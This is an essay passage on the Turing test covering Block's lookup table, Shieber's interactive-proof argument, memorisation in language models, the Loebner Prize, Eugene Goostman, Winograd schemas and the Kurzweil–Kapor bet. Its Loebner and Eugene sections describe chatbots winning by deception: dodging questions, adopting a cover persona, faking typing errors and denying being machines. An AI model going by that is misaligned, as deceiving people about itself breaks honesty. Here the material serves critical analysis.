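Block's lookup table argument works against anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse. But on Copeland's reading of Turing, a table too big to fit in the universe is not a counterexample.

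### Shieber's interactive proof

The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the size of the table to defend the test. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he concedes that passing does not logically entail intelligence, but argues that it can come extremely close, because a test can supply what computer scientists call an interactive proof. In such a proof, one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions, with a small, calculable chance of error.

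Shieber's example concerns two large networks of dots and lines. A prover claims that they differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. A verifier secretly picks one of the networks, relabels it at random and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they have the same structure, the prover can only guess, and has a 1 in 2^*k* chance of being right *k* times in a row. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

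A judge in a Turing test wants evidence of a general capacity to converse but sees only a few conversations. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three-quarters of a large number of darts land on red, at least half the board is very likely red. Suppose a machine has the general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions. The judge tries *k* sequences chosen at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to at least three-quarters of them. The probability of passing a machine that lacks the capacity is then below e^(−*k*/16). With 100 sequences this bound is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. Random typing could produce a sensible conversation by luck, but it has practically no chance of passing a long series of tests.

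The same reasoning limits what could be inside the machine. A table of replies to only the questions the judge asks would be small, but nobody knows beforehand which questions those will be. A table that does well on a random sample must therefore cover a large share of all possible questions, and the number of possible questions doubles with every character. Beyond some length, no physical object could hold such a table. A machine that keeps passing tests longer than this must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

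Shieber calculates the limit for several estimates of the available storage. He starts with a deliberately generous bound, one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics recognises, and rounds it up to 10^200 bits. The holographic principle, which limits the information in a region by its surface area, gives the 10^120 bits used above. It applies however finely matter divides, so it also rules out Block's electron-sized scribes. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates 10^90 bits, leaving out storage in gravity. The smallest storage figure in the table below comes from Shieber's later calculations. His times assume speech at 200 words a minute, but a judge in a Turing test types, so the last column gives the times for 40 words a minute.

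| Storage available | Bits | Questioning it could cover | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 10^28 | 94 characters | 6 seconds | 28 seconds |
| The universe, on Lloyd's estimate | 10^90 | 300 characters | 18 seconds | 1½ minutes |
| The universe, on the holographic limit | 10^120 | 400 characters | 24 seconds | 2 minutes |
| The universe, on Shieber's generous bound | 10^200 | 670 characters | 40 seconds | 3⅓ minutes |
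| The generous bound, raised by 1,000 orders of magnitude | 10^1200 | 4,000 characters | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |

The times hardly depend on the physics. Multiplying the storage by a thousand adds only ten characters, or about three seconds of typing.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for the speed of light. A store the size of the universe could in principle cover 36.6 seconds of speech, but most of it would be too far away to send a reply before the test ended. The limit therefore falls to about 27 seconds, or 18 if surface area limits storage. Shieber concludes that such an exchange is too short to count as a Turing test.

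The margin is smaller when the judge types. In a five-minute test, a judge who types for half the time at 40 words a minute produces 100 words, or 500 characters. That exceeds the holographic limit but not Shieber's generous bound. No one could use the whole universe to store a table, though, so five minutes is still long enough to rule out any table that people could build.

The weaker assumption is that the judge samples at random from all possible conversations. Real judges say hello and ask about the weather, so a table of replies to popular questions would do better than the calculation suggests. Shieber points out that a judge who builds on earlier answers can expose a machine much faster than random sampling would, but only if the judge tries to.

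He concludes that a transcript is weak evidence for anyone except the judge, since nobody else can be sure that the questions weren't arranged to suit the machine. He also concludes that two judges shouldn't test the same machine at the same time, because a six-line program would pass both tests by relaying each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did at chess.

### From "not a table" to "intelligent"

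Inferring intelligence from Shieber's result requires the further premise that anything able to converse without such an enormous store is intelligent. Shieber doesn't prove this premise. He says only that Block's argument against the test fails, and that some other argument might succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "serious gap" here, because ruling out the table doesn't rule out other kinds of mere simulation.

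Block suggested that a machine required only to do as well as a person might manage with a fairly small table and some tricks, since people misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. The tricks would be like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA picked out keywords and responded to "My father is afraid of everybody" with a question about what else came to mind about the user's father. When it found no keyword, it could return to something the user had said earlier.

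McDermott doubts that tricks would accomplish much. Suppose a judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and promises to ask about it later. A full table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer would naturally store the name in one place and use a single branch for all of them. But a program that did the same for topics, grammar and everything else people keep track of in conversation would be a serious piece of AI, not a trivial table. As McDermott puts it, "one man's tricks are another man's trade". He is right that anyone who claims a set of tricks would be enough should produce them. It remains unclear how many tricks would amount to intelligence, and the size of the universe is irrelevant to that question.

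Block also suggested a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. A more feasible version would simulate your neurons or your psychological mechanisms. Such a machine needn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, because it solves the same equations over and over. Block thought it was "arguably" unintelligent, but this is far less convincing than his comparison of the lookup table to a toaster, since simulating all your neurons involves rich processing. According to Shieber, Block later said the claim went too far.

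*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* tries to replace such intuitions with a number. It divides the logarithm of the number of distinguishable responses a system can give by the number of bits needed to store the system. A table with a million entries of 100 bits each scores about 20 divided by 100 million, or almost zero, however good its conversation. This fits Block's view that lookup tables aren't intelligent. But a judge at a keyboard can't work out the score without knowing the machine's size, and a low score for tables doesn't show that every system with a high score thinks.

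### Memorisation in language models

Language models make Block's worry more concrete, because they memorise some of their training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much they can hold by training hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). One set of tests used random data, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model could do well only by memorising. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the researchers enlarged the training set, the models memorised until they were full, then began to generalise and retained less about the particular data.

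The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement on its own small models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. According to the paper, the most a model stored in these runs is not an upper limit on what that kind of model could store.

The disagreement hardly matters for Block's argument. If the higher figure still holds for a model with a trillion parameters, the model could store 3.6 trillion bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 42, so at one bit per character, the model could hold a complete table for 42 characters of questioning, or about eight words. The lower figure gives 40 characters. A language model ten minutes into a conversation therefore isn't consulting a complete list of conversations.

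A language model might still be retrieving stored pieces. *Representation in large language models* (2025) tests the idea that language models are really lookup tables by considering how they handle unfamiliar inputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. In the Othello experiment, the researchers trained a model on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. When tested on the full range of games, it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the model with ordinary training.

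Another experiment gave a model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers shuffled the codes at random. They then shifted all the codes systematically, so that each colour had a new code but kept its relation to the others. The model is very unlikely to have seen these pairings before, yet it scored 36%. These scores are low, but a memorised list of codes and names would have been no use after the shift.

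Defenders of the lookup view can say that the retrieval is approximate. A translator that grouped words by shared letter pairs might put "kitty" with "kitten" and produce the right French word without having seen "kitty" before. *Representation in large language models* replies that a system that groups inputs by shared features already represents those features, so approximate retrieval is no longer an alternative to representation as an explanation. Even if that is right, Block wanted more than some kind of representation, and grouping words by spelling shows very little intelligence.

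A model can also seem competent by using shortcuts. The language model BERT did well on common tests of whether one sentence follows from another, partly by following the rule that a sentence implies anything made up of the same words. It failed when researchers chose examples where the rule doesn't work. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes similar brittleness in newer models, which pass many tests associated with sophisticated human thinking but can go wrong after small changes. So Block's worry still applies in a weaker form, because a model may pass by combining memorised text and shortcuts with real generalisation. Judges who keep to familiar questions won't expose a machine that can handle only familiar material, though the random sampling in Shieber's proof would.

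### What a longer test adds

Once a test is long enough to exclude Block's lookup table, making it longer gives no further protection against the table. There must be another reason for the test to last an hour or more.

A longer test might cover a wider range of abilities, but that breadth doesn't require one long conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that repeated games draw on arithmetic, the rules of games, some knowledge of politics and many other abilities, and that the amount of questioning may matter more than its duration. A hundred five-minute games with different judges take just over eight hours and will probably cover more ground than one eight-hour game. They also suit Shieber's calculation, where confidence grows with the number of independent trials.

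Memory, however, has to be tested within a single conversation, since each new game starts afresh. McDermott's judge has to wait a while before asking Pradeep's name. The wait would defeat a program that forgot everything after each reply, but it poses little difficulty for a language model. An hour of continuous typing at 40 words a minute produces only 2,400 words, and current models can process a whole transcript of that length before each reply.

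Consistency is a better reason for a long test. Ten statements about a person's life form 45 pairs that could conflict, and a hundred form 4,950, so the opportunities for contradiction grow much faster than the conversation. A human contestant can draw on an actual life, while the machine has to keep an invented one consistent. Catching a contradiction will identify the machine, though it may show only carelessness in maintaining a false story.

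Long tests also have drawbacks. Block remarks that any normal person would get bored in a long Turing test, and that few could pass one lasting ninety years. In an eight-hour test, a machine that never tired would have to fake tiredness to seem human, a skill that has little to do with intelligence.

Extra time is most useful when the judge uses it for something new. A judge could invent a card game, teach it to the contestant, play a few hands and then change one of the rules. The contestant would have to remember the game, apply the new rule consistently and work out how it changed the best strategy. That would be hard to fit into five minutes, and a store of old conversations wouldn't contain the game.

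## Eugene Goostman and the Loebner Prize: short contests and evasive answers

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, set up the Loebner Prize for the program that judges found most human in a Turing test. The contest ran every year from 1991 to 2019. The first one gave judges little time and little choice of subject, which made it hard to teach a contestant a new card game, for example. The contest has a poor reputation among AI researchers, partly because programs could do well by dodging questions. Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, dodged questions in similar ways in a different contest in 2014, and the organisers of that contest announced that the program had passed the Turing test.

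### ELIZA's tricks and the first contest

In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) describes the 1991 Loebner Prize contest at Boston's Computer Museum, where he was a referee. The organisers knew that no program could survive open questioning, so they limited each conversation to one topic and forbade "trickery or guile". They used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special knowledge of computers. Each judge was supposed to have about fifteen minutes with each contestant, but equipment failures and press deadlines cut this to about seven. The failures also left only two human contestants alongside the six programs.

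The judges ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. On average both humans ranked above every program, but five of the ten judges put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a machine, at least one of them because she knew too much about him.

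Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his program's topic. When a judge said he was ready for some fun and asked for a joke to lift the clouds, the program remarked that everybody talks about the weather. It then used ELIZA's method, repeating the judge's own words with the pronouns swapped after the opening "Why do you need to tell me". Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, sat on the prize committee, and a reporter found him "disturbed" by how easily the programs fooled people. He had seen this happen with ELIZA. In a 1976 book, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room soon after she began talking to it.

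The ELIZA effect is the habit of reading a mind into a simple program. Shieber compares it to seeing ships in clouds and doesn't regard it as a defect, since people need to be sensitive to faint patterns to learn and communicate. But it makes a test based on fooling people easy to pass, especially if the program has an excuse for talking nonsense, such as being whimsical, which lets it ignore a question and still be on topic.

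Kenneth Colby's program PARRY, which simulated a paranoid patient, benefited from a similar excuse in the early 1970s. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, probably because they expected paranoid patients to be unresponsive. Weizenbaum mocked the result by proposing a model of autism that never responded and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

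The ban on trickery also made it harder for judges to expose a program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

Shieber imagines a prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest, and everyone else spends the next year building bigger springs. Since nobody could invent the aerofoil in a year, the contest would reward work that led nowhere. Weintraub's program won the Loebner Prize again in 1992, on the topic of men and women.

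### Longer tests and unclaimed medals

The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995, according to Shah (2009), who helped to run several of the contests. The time limit changed several times. ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* reports that nine judges spent five minutes with each contestant at the 2003 contest in Guildford. From 2004 to 2007, judges had more than twenty minutes to question a program and a human side by side. They had only five minutes for the pair in 2008 and 2009, and twenty-five from 2010.

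In the five-minute tests of 2008, the program Elbot fooled three of twelve judges. In 2009, with the same time limit, no program fooled any judge. *David Levy Winner of 2009 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (Shah, 2009) includes an account by one of the 2009 judges, who wrote that none of the judges had difficulty telling the humans from the programs after the first or second turn. The humans changed the subject unpredictably, coped with sentence fragments, and made and corrected typing errors.

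The longer format produced the same result in 2011. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) records that no program fooled the main panel, which included a professor of AI and a technology journalist. Four schoolboys on a junior panel for 12- to 14-year-olds had only ten minutes a round, and they identified the machine every time. The programs and judges changed from year to year, so these results can't isolate the effect of time, but they suggest that an alert judge needed little time to expose the programs of that period.

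Loebner also offered two larger prizes, which nobody ever won. The $25,000 silver medal was for a program that could pass as human in text. Under the 2010 rules, it had to fool at least half of a panel of four or more judges who compared it with humans. To win the $100,000 gold medal, a program had to sound and look like a person too, the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported. The bronze medal went each year to the program the judges ranked highest, so the winner had often fooled nobody. For the last contest, in 2019, the organisers dropped the human contestants and invited the public to chat with entries they knew were programs.

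### A thirteen-year-old from Odessa

Eugene Goostman entered the Loebner Prize several times without winning. In 2011 it didn't reach the final. Twelve staff and students at Exeter voted on the programs' answers to questions such as whether an ant or an anteater is larger, and Eugene came eighth out of nine.

Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues began developing Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. They made Eugene a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa with a pet guinea pig. Veselov explained that a boy of that age can claim to know anything without being expected to know everything. Eugene's English could also be poor, since it wasn't his first language.

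Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah entered Eugene Goostman in their own series of tests. At Bletchley Park in 2012, it convinced 29% of the judges that it was human, according to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014). At the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, thirty judges each had five minutes to question Eugene and a human at the same time, and a third of them failed to identify it as a machine. The University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. It treated Turing's forecast of 70% correct identifications as his pass mark.

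*Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) contains the ten conversations in which Eugene escaped detection. One judge, a robotics expert who knew how such programs talk, decided that Eugene was human. When he asked how heavy Eugene was, it replied, "My grandfather taught me not to disclose non-solicited information about myself," then added that it had forgotten to ask where he was from. When he asked what it was aware of at that moment, it said it would rather not talk about it and asked for his profession. It answered a question about its age with "I'm a little boy 13 years old," but refused to tell him its qualifications.

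These answers would seem rude or strange from an adult, but a boy might well be cheeky to a stranger and have no qualifications to list. The persona also makes mistakes less suspicious, such as "Where do you came from, by the way?", which Eugene asked several judges. Researchers who later tested language models also gave them personas, although those models had far fewer gaps in knowledge to hide.

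Eugene's persona may have mattered less than the publicity suggested. Eugene gave its age in only one of the ten conversations, and in another it called itself a poor little Jewish boy. Two judges took it for a teenager and two for an adult, while four thought it was a non-native speaker of English. Warwick and Shah put more weight on its habit of taking over the conversation with stock questions. It was often less successful when the judge kept control of the conversation. Each judge had five minutes to divide between two contestants, and this habit used up much of that time. The ten judges sent Eugene between four and nine messages each, and several of these messages answered its questions about their jobs and home towns.

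The headline figure also depends on generous scoring. The judges could mark each contestant as human, machine or unsure, and the organisers counted "unsure" as a success for the program. Only six of the thirty judges, or 20%, said that Eugene was human. Four of those six also said that the other contestant was human, although the organisers had told them that every pair contained one machine. Only two of the thirty judges called Eugene the human and the human the machine. That is far below 50%, although it is not quite a win rate, because the judges did not have to choose between the two.

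The human contestants gave the judges little help. In Turing's game the human tries to show the judge who is who, but the organisers asked these people only to be themselves and not to reveal their identities. Many gave short, dull answers. One judge preferred Eugene's chatter to a woman's reasonable answer that her worst memory was doing badly in her school exams. Most of the human contestants in the ten conversations were adults, so the event didn't show that Eugene could pass for a child when compared with real children.

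In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, Aaronson tried an online version of the program. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer for an ant. The online version may have been older than the one in the contest, but Veselov himself didn't think Eugene could withstand a serious interrogator. He said the contest conditions had made Eugene's task simpler and called the result "no scientific breakthrough".

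### Does the test reward deception?

Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that anyone trying to pass the test would build "an artificial con artist". Their example was a Loebner winner that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. After Eugene's success, the psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar argument in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the trick to winning is mostly to avoid answering the questions.

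Hayes and Ford also thought the test was a badly designed experiment, because a machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference. If a machine passes, either it is intelligent or the judge didn't ask revealing enough questions. To know which, we would have to know what questions would reveal the difference, and that brings back the problem of defining intelligence, which the test was meant to avoid. Judges' standards also change. ELIZA impressed people when it was new, but by the time of the Loebner contests, judges took any resemblance to ELIZA as a sign that they were talking to a program.

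Defenders of the test can reply that these contests were weak versions of it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had bet that a machine would pass by 2029, refused to claim victory in 2014. He argued that presenting the program as a child with limited English effectively restricted the conversation, and that a naive judge is easy to fool in five minutes. When he tried Eugene himself, it kept asking where he lived after he had told it. Kurzweil still thought that a test with the right rules would be a good measure of human-level intelligence. Harnad (1992) had already defended the test against the charge of trickery in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, which calls indistinguishability from a human a scientific criterion.

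The Loebner results mostly support this reply. Evasion worked on some members of the public in 1991 and 2014, but it failed completely in 2009 and 2011, even against schoolchildren. A judge who treats a dodged question as a bad sign and asks it again removes most of the advantage of evasion. The examiner in Turing's sample conversation about the sonnet does nearly this, following each answer with a harder question.

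Even with better judges, a machine must still deny being one and hide anything it does too well, but it can no longer win by deception alone. If the judge keeps asking about a story they have both just read, the machine has to follow the story as well as lie about itself. The point about telling questions is harder to answer. A panel of experts can make it less likely that everyone has missed the revealing question, but it can't rule that out. Most tests of ability, including school examinations, share this weakness, and people usually cope with it by varying the questions and the examiners.

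### The Winograd schema challenge

Marcus wanted to replace the conversation with a test that was harder to trick. In January 2015 he and two colleagues brought about fifty researchers to Austin, Texas, to discuss alternatives. The best known is the Winograd schema challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern developed from an example that the AI pioneer Terry Winograd wrote in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The machine must identify who feared violence. Most people answer at once that the councilmen did. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead.

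This format seemed to block the tricks that had worked in the Loebner contests. Programs had no judge to charm, and one that changed the subject got the question wrong. The paired sentences also guard against crude shortcuts. A program that always linked "they" to the councilmen, perhaps because councils and permits often appear together, would get one version right and the other wrong. Searching the web would not help much either, since the answer depends on ordinary knowledge about councils and protests that people rarely write down. Morgenstern and her colleagues hoped the challenge would separate comprehension from imitation of it.

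The Winograd Schema Challenge looked very difficult at first. Scientific American reports that the best of four systems got 58% of sixty questions right in 2016. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, and the researchers wanted 90% for a pass. Marcus wrote that combining knowledge of the world with language in this way was still far out of reach for machines.

One early method of solving Winograd schemas with a language model was to replace the pronoun with each possible answer and see which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Further training on similar problems raised scores much higher. By 2019, a model trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 such problems, got 90% of the original schemas right. On WinoGrande itself, which was filtered to remove giveaway word patterns, the best models got only 79%, compared with 94% for people. Some of the success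 on the original schemas therefore probably came from clues that their designers had missed, although later models have narrowed the gap on the harder set too.

The designers had assumed that no program could answer these questions without common sense, which seemed reasonable before anyone had trained a program on billions of words. Any fixed test of general intelligence relies on a similar guess about which methods will work. Once the questions are public, developers can also train on similar ones, so a rising score may reflect preparation for that kind of question more than general ability.

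A fixed test has advantages over conversation. It gives every machine the same questions, doesn't depend on a judge's mood, and measures partial progress, which Hayes and Ford complained the imitation game could not do. But its questions can't change in response to the answers. In a conversation, a judge can make up a new schema about something the contestant has just said, ask for the reasoning behind the answer, and then change a detail to see whether the reasoning changes with it. The judges who talked to Eugene about the weather could have done this, but did little of it.

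## The Kurzweil and Kapor wager: a test lasting hours

Ray Kurzweil refused to claim victory on the basis of Eugene Goostman's five-minute conversations because he had bet on a much longer test. In 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor predicted that none would. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) explain their reasons in *Bet 1*. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

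### The rules

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or name someone to sit for them, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know, even by reputation. The computer is the fourth contestant.

Each judge chats by text with each of the four contestants for two hours, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours of interviews in all. The humans and the computer are all told to respond in as human a way as possible, and any of them may invent a life story. In Turing's game, by contrast, the human contestant tries to help the judge.

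A "Human" is someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". This is presumably meant to prevent anyone from consulting an AI during the interviews, and it would also stop a judge from running the replies through software. Read strictly, though, it would exclude almost everyone who owns a phone. A "Computer" can be any nonbiological system, including a simulation of neurons, but it can't contain living neurons.

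After the interviews, each judge calls each contestant human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank, the middle one of the three it receives, equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three human contestants.

The ranking forces a judge to compare the contestants. Without it, a generous judge might call everybody human, as some of Eugene's judges did in 2014.

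Here is an invented set of results, with each judge's verdict followed by the rank:

| Contestant | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | human, 3 | human, 2 | machine, 1 | 2 |
| Alice | human, 4 | human, 4 | human, 3 | 4 |
| Ben | human, 2 | machine, 1 | human, 2 | 2 |
| Carla | machine, 1 | human, 3 | human, 4 | 3 |

The computer meets the first condition, because Judges 1 and 2 call it human. Its median rank of 2 ties with Ben's but is below Alice's and Carla's, so it fails the second condition and Kapor is still ahead. If Judge 2 had ranked the computer just above Carla, its median would have risen to 3, hers would have dropped to 2, and the computer would have passed. The result of a whole day of interviews can depend on how one judge ranks two contestants whom that judge already considers human.

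In that second version, the computer passes even though Judge 3 identified it, perhaps with certainty after catching it in a flat contradiction. A pass under these rules therefore means that the machine fooled most of a small panel. That is impressive after two hours with each judge, but it is weaker than being indistinguishable from a person.

The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the computer imitated people perfectly, each judge could only rank the four contestants at random and call the lowest one a machine. The computer would then have a 9 in 16 chance, or about 56%, of passing any one trial. Over three trials, its chance of success would be 92% if it needed one pass, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three. The committee can settle such details, and its decision on this one could determine who wins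 the bet.

Kurzweil or a committee member can call for a session before 2029 if they raise the money for it. Long Now doesn't have to hold more than two such sessions before the final one in 2029.

### Kurzweil's reasons and Kapor's

Kurzweil thinks written language can fully express human thinking, so a competent judge can probe all of it through a keyboard. The judge can jump from the news to the contestant's childhood to what something felt like. He claims that a machine could not pass a properly designed test using tricks or any method simpler than those behind human intelligence. Shieber's proof left this premise open, and Kurzweil doesn't prove it either. The claim is easier to believe for his test, which lasts hours, than for a five-minute one. He notes that the machine must also keep up an invented life story, which most people can't do convincingly.

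Kurzweil takes a pass to mean human-level AI. In 2002 he wrote that the test measures performance, and that no objective test of consciousness is free of philosophical assumptions. But he predicted that people would treat such machines as conscious, if only because the machines would "get mad at us" otherwise. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he went further and said he would personally believe a machine was conscious if it passed a valid test, though he couldn't prove it. He thinks a valid test lasts for hours and has a judge who knows what computers can and can't do. He complained that the language models of the time could tell you how many legs ten elephants have, but then fail when you asked about eleven.

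Kurzweil's 2002 forecast assumed that engineers would copy the brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second to get 20 million billion operations per second, and expected ordinary chips to reach that speed before 2020. He predicted that scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and reveal the brain's methods. Engineers would then build a machine on the same principles, and it would educate itself by reading everything. Language models have since gained most of their ability from text, without a map of anybody's brain, and by 2022 Kurzweil expected an improved language model to win him the bet.

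Kapor doubted that a computer could learn enough from reading to pass. People learn mostly from experience, he argued, and book learning builds on that. Much of what they know about how things look, smell and feel is tacit, so it never gets into books. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since he thought both depended on recalling facts. But he couldn't imagine one convincing a smart judge "bent on exposing it" that it was a creature with a body, emotions and self-awareness.

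Kapor also pointed to AI's record of overconfidence. In the 1980s, investors poured money into expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists, and lost much of it when the programs worked only in narrow areas. He expected the comparison of the brain to a computer to go out of fashion, as the comparison to a telephone switchboard had. That history was a fair reason for doubt in 2002, though it was little evidence about a method nobody had yet tried at scale.

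Kapor's main argument is that computers don't have human experiences and that this lack will show in what they write. The second claim could be false even if the first is true. To win the bet, he needs questions that people can answer only because they have lived as people. A psychologist had proposed some questions of this kind twelve years earlier.

### Flugblogs and the seagull test

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, suggests asking both contestants to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a new Kellogg's breakfast cereal. Most English speakers would agree that it's awful. French's explanation is that we unconsciously associate "flug" with "ugly", "thug" and "ugh", and "blogs" with "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" starts with the same syllable and would be a terrible name for a glamorous film star, but it's a rather sweet one for a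 teddy bear because it also calls up "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling.

French calls such questions subcognitive because the answers come from associations below the level of conscious thought. The questions can also use real words, for example by asking how good dry leaves are as hiding places, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. Definitions of leaves don't mention that children hide in piles of them. He would also use reaction times, since people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog".

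The day before the test, the judge tries the questions on a group of people and works out their average answers. During the test, the judge picks the contestant whose answers are closer to those averages. French thinks a machine that hasn't experienced the world as people do would lose every time, because nobody could program in all the associations of a lifetime and a judge can always make up new words.

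Even the shape of the body matters. French imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience riding a bicycle, crawling and wearing long trousers differently, so its associations would differ too, and a patient judge could find this out by text. Turing wanted the teleprinter to keep physical differences out of the test, but French thinks questions like these let the judge detect them.

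Banning the questions wouldn't help, because they can't be clearly separated from ordinary ones. Turing's examiner asks whether anyone would like to be compared to a winter's day, and the answer depends on what winter is like for people. A ban strict enough to exclude that question would leave only ones like "What is the capital of France?"

French agrees with Turing that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but he objects that almost nothing intelligent would pass. He illustrates this with a parable. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers can't agree on a definition of flight. They decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can never tell it from a seagull on a pair of radar screens. The test correctly rejects snowballs and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, because it tests for "flight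 as practiced by a Nordic seagull".

In the same way, passing the Turing test would be sufficient to show intelligence, but only humans, or near copies of them, could pass. The test also doesn't measure degrees of intelligence. French thinks a dog is more intelligent than a sparrow and less intelligent than an eight-year-old, and a test of intelligence in general ought to reflect that.

French assumes the machine poses as someone from the judge's own culture, so it can't use poor English as an excuse. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules have no such restriction and allow fictional histories. A machine could claim to have grown up on a farm in Mongolia, which would explain odd opinions about American cereal. A human contestant who really had grown up there would have the same odd opinions, and French's method would misidentify that person as the machine.

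### Can reading replace living?

Peter Turney, a computer scientist at Canada's National Research Council, gave the first serious answer to French in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001). He took questions from *Peeking behind the screen*, French's later paper on the same theme, and used AltaVista, a search engine that then indexed about 350 million web pages, to measure how often words appeared near one another.

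For the teddy bear, he counted the pages mentioning "teddy" on which a word beginning with "Flu" came within ten words of "bear". He divided this by the number of pages containing both "bear" and "teddy". He used similar searches for an accountant in a film and a glamorous actress, then stretched the three results to fit a scale from 1 to 10:

| "Flugly" as a name for | Matching pages | Out of | Rating |
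|---|---|---|---|
| a teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |
| an accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| a glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |

This is the order French had given. As musical instruments, coconut shells scored 10, radios 4 and banana peels 1. Turney fixed his method in advance and allowed himself one try per question. He reports that French seemed to find the answers human-like.

Turney's numbers are less reliable than they look. The one match for the actress came from a page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, where "Fluid" appeared near "actress". Turney chose the search terms himself and checked the ratings only with an informal survey. On smells, his program rated newly cut grass and fresh bread at 10, but it gave a wet bath towel 5, the default when there was no evidence. Only three pages mentioned a wet bath towel and smell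 together, and none of them had "nice" or "bad" in the right place. This is rather good evidence for Kapor, because everyone knows what a wet towel smells like but hardly anyone had written it down.

Language models are much less limited. They learn from far more text than Turney could search, and they don't need to find the exact phrase. People write a good deal about mildew, damp laundry and gym bags, and a model can combine this information. People's writing often implies things they never state outright. So training on human text can probably supply the associations that French claimed only experience could, at least for most questions a judge could ask by text. Reaction times are a possible exception, but fractions of a second are hard to measure through a chat window, and a machine can delay its replies.

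French's scoring method may favour the machine. Suppose people's ratings of "Flugblogs" average 2 out of 10, but individuals typically differ from the average by 1.5 points. A language model, having learnt from millions of people, might guess the average to within half a point. Over fifty such questions, it would almost certainly come closer to the average than the human contestant, and French's judge would call it the human. A better judge would be suspicious of anyone so typical. If the machine responded by adding eccentricities, the judge would need to know which ones usually occur together in people.

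French's point that the test is narrow still holds, since a brilliant alien would fail it. Turney agrees, and adds that he would find it more exciting to build a machine whose intelligence was *not* like ours. But French's claim that a pass is sufficient becomes less secure, because he thought a machine would need a human-like life to pass. If a machine can learn our associations by reading, its opinion of a cereal name no longer shows that it has ever eaten breakfast. Kapor could therefore lose the bet and still be right that the computer had no human experiences.

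### Machines that are too able or too honest

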